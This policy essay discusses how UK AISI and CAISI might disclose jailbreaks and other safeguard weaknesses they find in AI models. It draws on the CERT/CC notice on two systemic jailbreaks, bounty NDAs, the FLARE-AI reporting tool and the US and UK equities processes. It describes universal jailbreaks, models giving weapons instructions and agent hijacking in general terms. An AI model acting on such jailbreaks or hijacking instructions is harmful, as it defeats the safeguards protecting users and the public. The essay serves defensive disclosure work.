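Many people who report software flaws publish them on a fixed deadline. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI appears to have published a general rule like this for the weaknesses it finds in AI safeguards. They could adopt the software rule, or keep deciding case by case on the grounds that jailbreaks are too different from software bugs. They could also announce every weakness by a deadline but keep the method of exploiting it secret.

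### The case for a deadline

A deadline makes it hard to withhold a finding, even when both the developer and the institute would prefer to. If the same deadline applies to every company, the officials who have to work with a company no longer decide when to publish findings about it. The company also has less reason to see the notice as hostile if the institute always publishes on, say, day 45.

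Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that researchers and vendors reached this compromise only after a long struggle. They take as their model CERT/CC, which has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. No vendor owns a flaw reported there or can suppress it indefinitely.

Government testers may struggle to get the same terms as independent software researchers. Those researchers could publish a flaw on the day they found it, so vendors gained by agreeing to an embargo of a few months. A government tester has less to bargain with because it depends on the developer for early access. A disclosure deadline would be easier to introduce for models already on sale. If UK AISI and CAISI used the same deadline, a company couldn't get a longer one by working with only one of them.

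### Why jailbreaks fit the rule badly

Many jailbreaks have no lasting patch. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that weaknesses in machine-learning models are often harder to identify precisely than software flaws but can be easy to exploit. It concludes that some disclosure practices must adapt. Google says it does not run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

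Both views have some support. OpenAI addressed the specific jailbreaks that UK AISI reported in GPT-5.6, but the institute expected to find similar ones. A deadline can therefore still set when the public hears about the problem, even though the developer won't have solved it by then.

Another difficulty is that one jailbreak may work on several companies' models. In May, the disclosure policy newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) discussed a universal jailbreak found by UK AISI and called such findings coordination problems rather than bugs for a single vendor to fix. Software has the same problem when many products share a flawed component, and CERT/CC has already tried its usual approach on jailbreaks.

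CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) is the public notice from that case. Two researchers had each reported a jailbreak that worked, with almost the same wording, on most of the leading chatbots. CERT/CC notified OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. It published the notice on 25 April, which gave the first five companies 50 days to respond, Meta 38 and X 17. The notice also lists Microsoft's Copilot as affected but doesn't list Microsoft among the companies notified.

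Only DeepSeek supplied a statement. It called the finding a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in the system's architecture, and promised to keep improving its protections. According to the notice, various vendors changed their services to stop the jailbreaks, but it lists the other six companies' status as "unknown", so a reader can't tell which products were safe by 25 April.

The case shows that a finder can warn several competing AI companies and publish on a common date without a contract with any of them. It also shows that a deadline achieves little if companies don't have to say what they did in response. A government tester could do better by retesting each product and publishing the results.

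The remaining objection is that publishing a weakness may help attackers exploit it. CERT/CC's notice outlined how both jailbreaks worked, which was perhaps tolerable because CERT/CC considered them low in severity on their own. The same outline of a universal biological jailbreak could do serious harm. But almost all of that danger comes from describing the method, so government testers could still announce that the weakness exists.

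### Announcing the weakness and keeping the method secret

The middle course is to publish, on a fixed date, that each weakness exists, its general class and how long it took to fix, and to keep the method private for as long as anyone could use it. This keeps most of the pressure on developers, since customers and journalists can ask why a fix took 60 days without knowing how the attack worked.

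The drawback is that outsiders can't check a fix themselves, so they have to trust the developer and the institute. UK AISI and CAISI, which already test some models together, could reduce this problem by checking each other's findings. For example, one could confirm that a jailbreak the other had reported no longer worked.

Since developers can mean several things by "fixed", it would be fairest to count the time to fix from the report to the day the product passes a retest that includes attack variants the developer hasn't seen.

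UK AISI finds universal jailbreaks in every system it tests, so just announcing another one would soon stop being news. The time taken to fix them would probably differ a lot between companies, and buyers could use that to compare developers.

### What the British government advises

In September 2025 the NCSC and UK AISI published a joint post on whether software disclosure methods suit AI safeguards. Robert Kirk, a research scientist at UK AISI, wrote it with the NCSC's technical director for security of AI research, named only as Kate S. in the post. Rowe reports in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that they started from the NCSC's Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit. They also drew on UK AISI's testing of safeguards and its experience judging a public contest to attack AI agents.

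The post covers "safeguard bypass bounty programmes", which pay for reports, and "safeguard bypass disclosure programmes". Infosecurity Magazine summarises its main principles. A developer should define the programme's scope clearly, so that participants know what counts as success. It should review its own safeguards and deal with the weaknesses it finds before inviting outsiders. It should also make reports easy to track and reproduce, for example by giving each one a unique ID and providing tools to copy and share conversations.

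The paper left open what else AI developers could borrow from cybersecurity, what incentives participants need, and how developers should fix the weaknesses. It also left open how to judge severity without knowing where a customer will use the model, how public the programmes should be, and whether companies could work together on attacks that transfer between models. CERT/CC had faced that last question in practice that spring.

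The post gives developers voluntary advice on how to receive reports from outsiders. It sets no rule for what UK AISI or the NCSC should do with a weakness they find themselves.

Some of the advice would still suit a government finder. If UK AISI gave each report an ID, it could publish a log showing, for example, that report 14 went to a developer on 3 March and that the fix passed a retest on 19 March.

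### Confidentiality in bug bounties

Outside researchers need these programmes because many companies have no suitable way to receive a report. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Only 18% addressed AI security in their policies. Jailbreaks were in scope in 27% of cases, compared with 71% for prompt injection, in which attackers plant instructions to hijack an AI system. Companies are evidently more willing to treat prompt injection as a security problem than jailbreaks.

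OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To take part, researchers have to apply, be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic's terms forbid participants from disclosing jailbreaks, even resolved ones, without its express consent, and OpenAI's NDA covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

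Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that an NDA can prevent someone from publishing a dangerous prompt before the company has blocked it. They argue that the NDAs in AI bounties go well beyond that and protect the companies' reputations more than public safety. In software, a researcher traditionally kept quiet for a few months and could still warn other affected companies privately. The AI bounties' NDAs have no end date, and it isn't clear that a participant may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness.

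If a participant can't share a finding without consent, UK AISI and CAISI may never hear about a serious jailbreak unless the developer tells them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want NDAs to let participants report findings to government bodies and other affected developers. Participants would still have to keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, but could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period.

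Developers may be able to manage without such broad terms, as Anthropic does in another of its programmes. After the suspension of Fable 5, the company opened a channel for reporting jailbreaks that get hacking help from that model. Anyone can submit one without an NDA, publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other companies. The programme pays nothing, however, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic created it under pressure from the government's intervention. They don't see why biological jailbreaks should get a less open channel. Biological information stays dangerous for longer, which is a reasonable argument for keeping the prompts secret, but not for hiding the existence of a jailbreak that has been resolved.

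They also ask developers to keep their programmes open all year and regularly share jailbreak data and defences with each other. For the longer term, they propose handing much of the work to an independent clearinghouse.

### A clearinghouse, FLARE-AI and the Frontier Model Forum

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse would take reports from researchers and users and verify their identities. It would grade each report by a common standard, with help from outside specialists, then notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. The developers would have a limited embargo in which to fix the weakness. Afterwards, the clearinghouse would pay the finder a reward funded by the developers, help the finder publish, and release statistics on how quickly each model's weaknesses were fixed.

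The proposal directly addresses weaknesses that several companies share. But the clearinghouse would need most large developers to join, and it would depend on their money. It would also hold working attacks on the world's most capable models, making it an attractive target for theft by criminals and foreign intelligence services.

Parts of a system for disclosing AI flaws already exist. Shayne Longpre, a researcher at MIT, and colleagues published a paper on flaw disclosure in 2025, following a workshop the year before. Workshop participants had called for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes at AI companies and better infrastructure for sharing those reports, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. They also wanted these arrangements to cover safety problems as well as conventional security flaws, and legal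 protection for researchers who test AI systems in good faith.

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) turned these ideas into a working tool. They first compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. The systems asked for very different information, on forms with between 7 and 53 fields, and only three allowed anonymous reports. The researchers also found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. A finder who wants to alert every company that may be affected has to fill in a separate form for each.

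FLARE-AI replaces those forms with one. The finder answers six required questions and any optional ones that seem useful. The questions cover whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which the tool doesn't accept because possessing the evidence may be a crime. The tool suggests recipients based on the answers, and the finder chooses which of them should get the report. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally, which reduces the risk of theft.

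CERT/CC is one of the recipients. Carnegie Mellon University says FLARE-AI reports go into VINCE, CERT/CC's coordination platform. CERT/CC's experts review each report and, if they think it worthwhile, arrange disclosure with the affected developers and with companies that build products on those developers' models. They can also publish a notice, as they did for the two jailbreaks in 2025.

FLARE-AI reaches only a few organisations for now. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, called it a demo when they released it on 1 July and said they were still working on delivery to most recipients. The American government has since complicated one of the routes. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC)'s *Vulnerability Reporting Form* carries a notice that, after 17 November 2026, anyone who wants the cyber-defence agency CISA to act on a report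 must use CISA's own new platform. A report sent to CERT/CC through FLARE-AI may therefore not lead CISA to act.

A government institute could use FLARE-AI's report format without sending anything through the tool. Each developer would then receive the same details in the same order. An institute should be more careful about using the tool to send a universal biological jailbreak, given the risk of leaks.

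Developers can also share information with each other under an agreement that the Frontier Model Forum has arranged among its members. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to use it heavily and to publish how much they use it. At present, outsiders can't tell whether a company that learns of a jailbreak from UK AISI passes it on. The agreement could get technical details to other members quickly, but companies outside the forum and the public would get nothing from it.

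### When a government might want to keep a weakness

Independent finders usually want a fix, credit or money. A government may also want to use a flaw for spying, which gives it a reason not to tell the company. Britain and the United States both have formal procedures for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret.

The White House published the charter of the American procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in November 2017. An "equity" here means an agency's interest in what happens to a flaw. The charter sets out these steps:

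1. An agency that finds a new flaw, unknown to the public, submits it to a secretariat at the NSA and recommends disclosing it or keeping it secret.
2. The secretariat tells the other participating agencies. Those with an interest have five business days to agree or object.
3. If they disagree, their specialists have seven business days to look for a consensus. If they fail, a review board of officials from across government decides, by majority vote if necessary.
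4. An agency that still objects can take the case to the National Security Council.
5. If the decision is to disclose, the government tells the vendor, within seven business days if possible. If the decision is to keep the flaw secret, the board reconsiders it every year.

The process has some large gaps. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* quotes Andrew Crocker of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, who objected that flaws obtained under an NDA can avoid the process. FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) reports another criticism from Andi Wilson of the think tank New America, that any administration can rewrite the process at will because it is "policy not law".

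Britain revealed its own Equities Process a year later. The process belongs to GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency that includes the NCSC. IPCO, the office that oversees the use of surveillance powers, describes how it works in the *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019*.

1. An analyst at GCHQ "or elsewhere within government" finds a vulnerability. The starting position is that disclosing it is in the national interest.
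2. A technical panel of specialists from the intelligence agencies considers it.
3. An Equity Board, whose chair usually comes from the NCSC, takes part in the decision. Other departments send representatives as required.
4. An oversight committee under the NCSC's chief executive checks that the process is working and can consider cases that the board passes up to it.

In exceptional cases, the chief executive can refer a decision to the director of GCHQ and then to the foreign secretary, according to SecurityWeek's *UK Spy Agency Joins NSA in Sharing Zero-Day Disclosure Process*. Officials consider whether there are other ways to reduce the danger, the flaw's intelligence value, and the risk secrecy would create for Britain and its allies. They review each decision within 12 months, according to ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community*.

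When IPCO inspected the process in 2019, it saw careful decisions about individual flaws but questioned how far GCHQ was assessing the combined risk of all the flaws it kept secret. IPCO's oversight has had a basis in law since December 2022, according to its page *The Equities Process*. In *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process*, the industry group Cybersecurity Tech Accord welcomed the publication but wanted people from companies and civil society among the decision-makers, who seemed to come almost entirely from the intelligence agencies.

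The British agencies do disclose some very valuable flaws. Weaver (2019), in *The GCHQ's Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, discusses BlueKeep, which could give an attacker complete control of a computer running an older version of Windows. The NCSC reported the flaw to Microsoft, but Weaver points out that outsiders don't know whether GCHQ had used it first or had caught someone else using it.

In the best-known American case, the NSA kept a Windows flaw secret and built an attack called EternalBlue, which thieves then obtained. The agency warned Microsoft, which released a patch, but two months later the WannaCry attack used EternalBlue against computers whose owners hadn't installed the patch. WannaCry cost Britain's National Health Service an estimated £92 million. A secret jailbreak, which might be only a page of text, could leak in the same way.

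### Whether the equities processes cover jailbreaks

Neither process mentions jailbreaks in its published description. The American charter was written for flaws in information systems, and it excludes some kinds of misuse, such as using a device's available features to make it operate in a non-standard way. A jailbreak seems similar, because the user types into the box provided and the software runs as designed. CVE, the international catalogue of software flaws, has a similar limit. NVIDIA notes that CVE's policy requires a weakness to violate a product's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A jailbreak that produces dangerous advice may not violate any of these. NVIDIA also argues that it is usually wrong to list an individual AI model in CVE.

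The British wording is broader. It covers "vulnerabilities found in technology", which could include a jailbreak, and allows for discoveries made outside GCHQ. But it defines an equity as a vulnerability known to GCHQ, so the process probably doesn't apply if UK AISI finds a jailbreak and tells only the developer. It might apply if UK AISI asks the NCSC for help, because GCHQ would then know about the jailbreak. *GCHQ and the NCSC publish the UK Equities Process* describes the process as the intelligence community's way of handling its own discoveries, which suggests that its designers didn't have a civilian AI institute in mind.

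Both processes almost certainly cover ordinary software bugs in AI products, such as the two CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, unless an exemption applies. CAISI reported its attack to OpenAI immediately, so it evidently didn't wait for a long review. The NDA exemption may explain this, if CAISI's agreement with OpenAI required confidentiality. Agent hijacking falls between a bug and a jailbreak, but a hijacker who reads someone's email has clearly breached confidentiality, so there is a good argument for including hijacking in both processes.

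An intelligence agency would also have more use for hijacking than for most jailbreaks. If a foreign official lets an AI agent read their email, the agency could spy on the official by hijacking the agent. A jailbreak mainly gives its user answers the model would otherwise refuse, and a government can often get those by asking the developer for a helpful-only model. If it used a jailbreak on a closed model instead, the company could see the conversations in its logs. Officials might still want to leave a jailbreak unfixed so they could watch criminals who were using it, or to keep one for use on a foreign company's model.

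For most jailbreaks, the institutes would give up little by promising to report every safeguard weakness to the developer and never to hold one back for intelligence use. Neither institute seems to have made that promise publicly. Such a promise would reassure companies that give them classifier scores and unreleased models, particularly in the United States, where the NSA's director helps run the new early-access system.

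### One jailbreak, three companies

Suppose UK AISI finds a universal jailbreak in Company A's chatbot and then discovers that it also works on the chatbots of Companies B and C. Only A and B have agreements with the institute. The table shows who would learn about the jailbreak under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | A | B | C | The public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing voluntary agreements | Yes | Probably, if A's terms let the institute reuse the method | Only if the institute chooses to tell it | Only if A or the institute publishes |
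| CERT/CC's usual practice | Yes | Yes | Yes | After 45 days |
| Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse | Yes | Yes, at the same time as A | Yes, at the same time as A | After a limited embargo |
| FLARE-AI | If the finder selects it | If the finder selects it | If the finder selects it | If a recipient such as CERT/CC publishes |
| Frontier Model Forum's agreement | Already knows | If it is a member and A shares the finding | If it is a member and A shares the finding | No |
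| Secrecy under an equities process | No | No | No | No |

The table omits the NCSC and UK AISI post because it treats attacks that transfer between models as an open question. It also omits bounty NDAs because they wouldn't bind the institute. But if an independent researcher had found the same jailbreak through A's bounty, an NDA might have kept B and C from ever hearing about it.

Under the existing agreements, the institute would tell A's engineers at once. Telling B could be awkward if the testers had used A's classifier scores to develop the method, because A might say the method contained its confidential information. The institute could avoid this dispute if its agreements already allowed it to share such methods with other developers, as long as it left out how A's safeguards work.

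C is a harder case because the institute may have only a public email address for it, and reports sent to such addresses don't always get a meaningful response. Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak to xAI's safety address in October 2025, with evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. A government letter would presumably get more attention, but C would have no duty to answer it or keep its contents secret.

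The jailbreak would also give C a working attack on two competitors. CERT/CC's practice and the clearinghouse both favour telling everyone. That is right for the existence of the weakness, but it makes sense to share the attack text more slowly. The institute could warn all three companies on the same day and send C the text only after C had agreed to protect it. Until then, it could tell C the general class of the weakness and the subjects on which C's safeguards had failed. If C were a company in a hostile country and the jailbreak concerned biological weapons, the institute might never send the text.

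Suppose A passes a retest on day 5 and B on day 20, while C doesn't reply. If the institute waits for everyone before publishing, the company that ignored the warning decides when the public learns of the weakness. If the publication date were fixed at day 45, the institute could publish a short notice that A took five days, B took 20 and C hadn't responded. Naming C would tell attackers which product was still vulnerable, but they would have to find the method themselves, and C's customers could add their own protections or switch to another product. Until day 45, A would have to avoid describing the class of weakness in its system card, because B and C might still be exposed.

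The institute would also have to decide when to tell other parts of government. If it consulted the NCSC before it contacted the companies, officials could at least argue that the jailbreak belonged in the Equities Process, and the companies might have to wait for a decision. SecurityWeek reports that the British and American processes each exempt flaws that the other country has shared, so a jailbreak that UK AISI shared with the US government might not get an American review at all. The institute can avoid most of these problems by reporting to the companies first, or at the same time, because an intelligence agency has little left to keep secret once a developer knows about a weakness and can close it.
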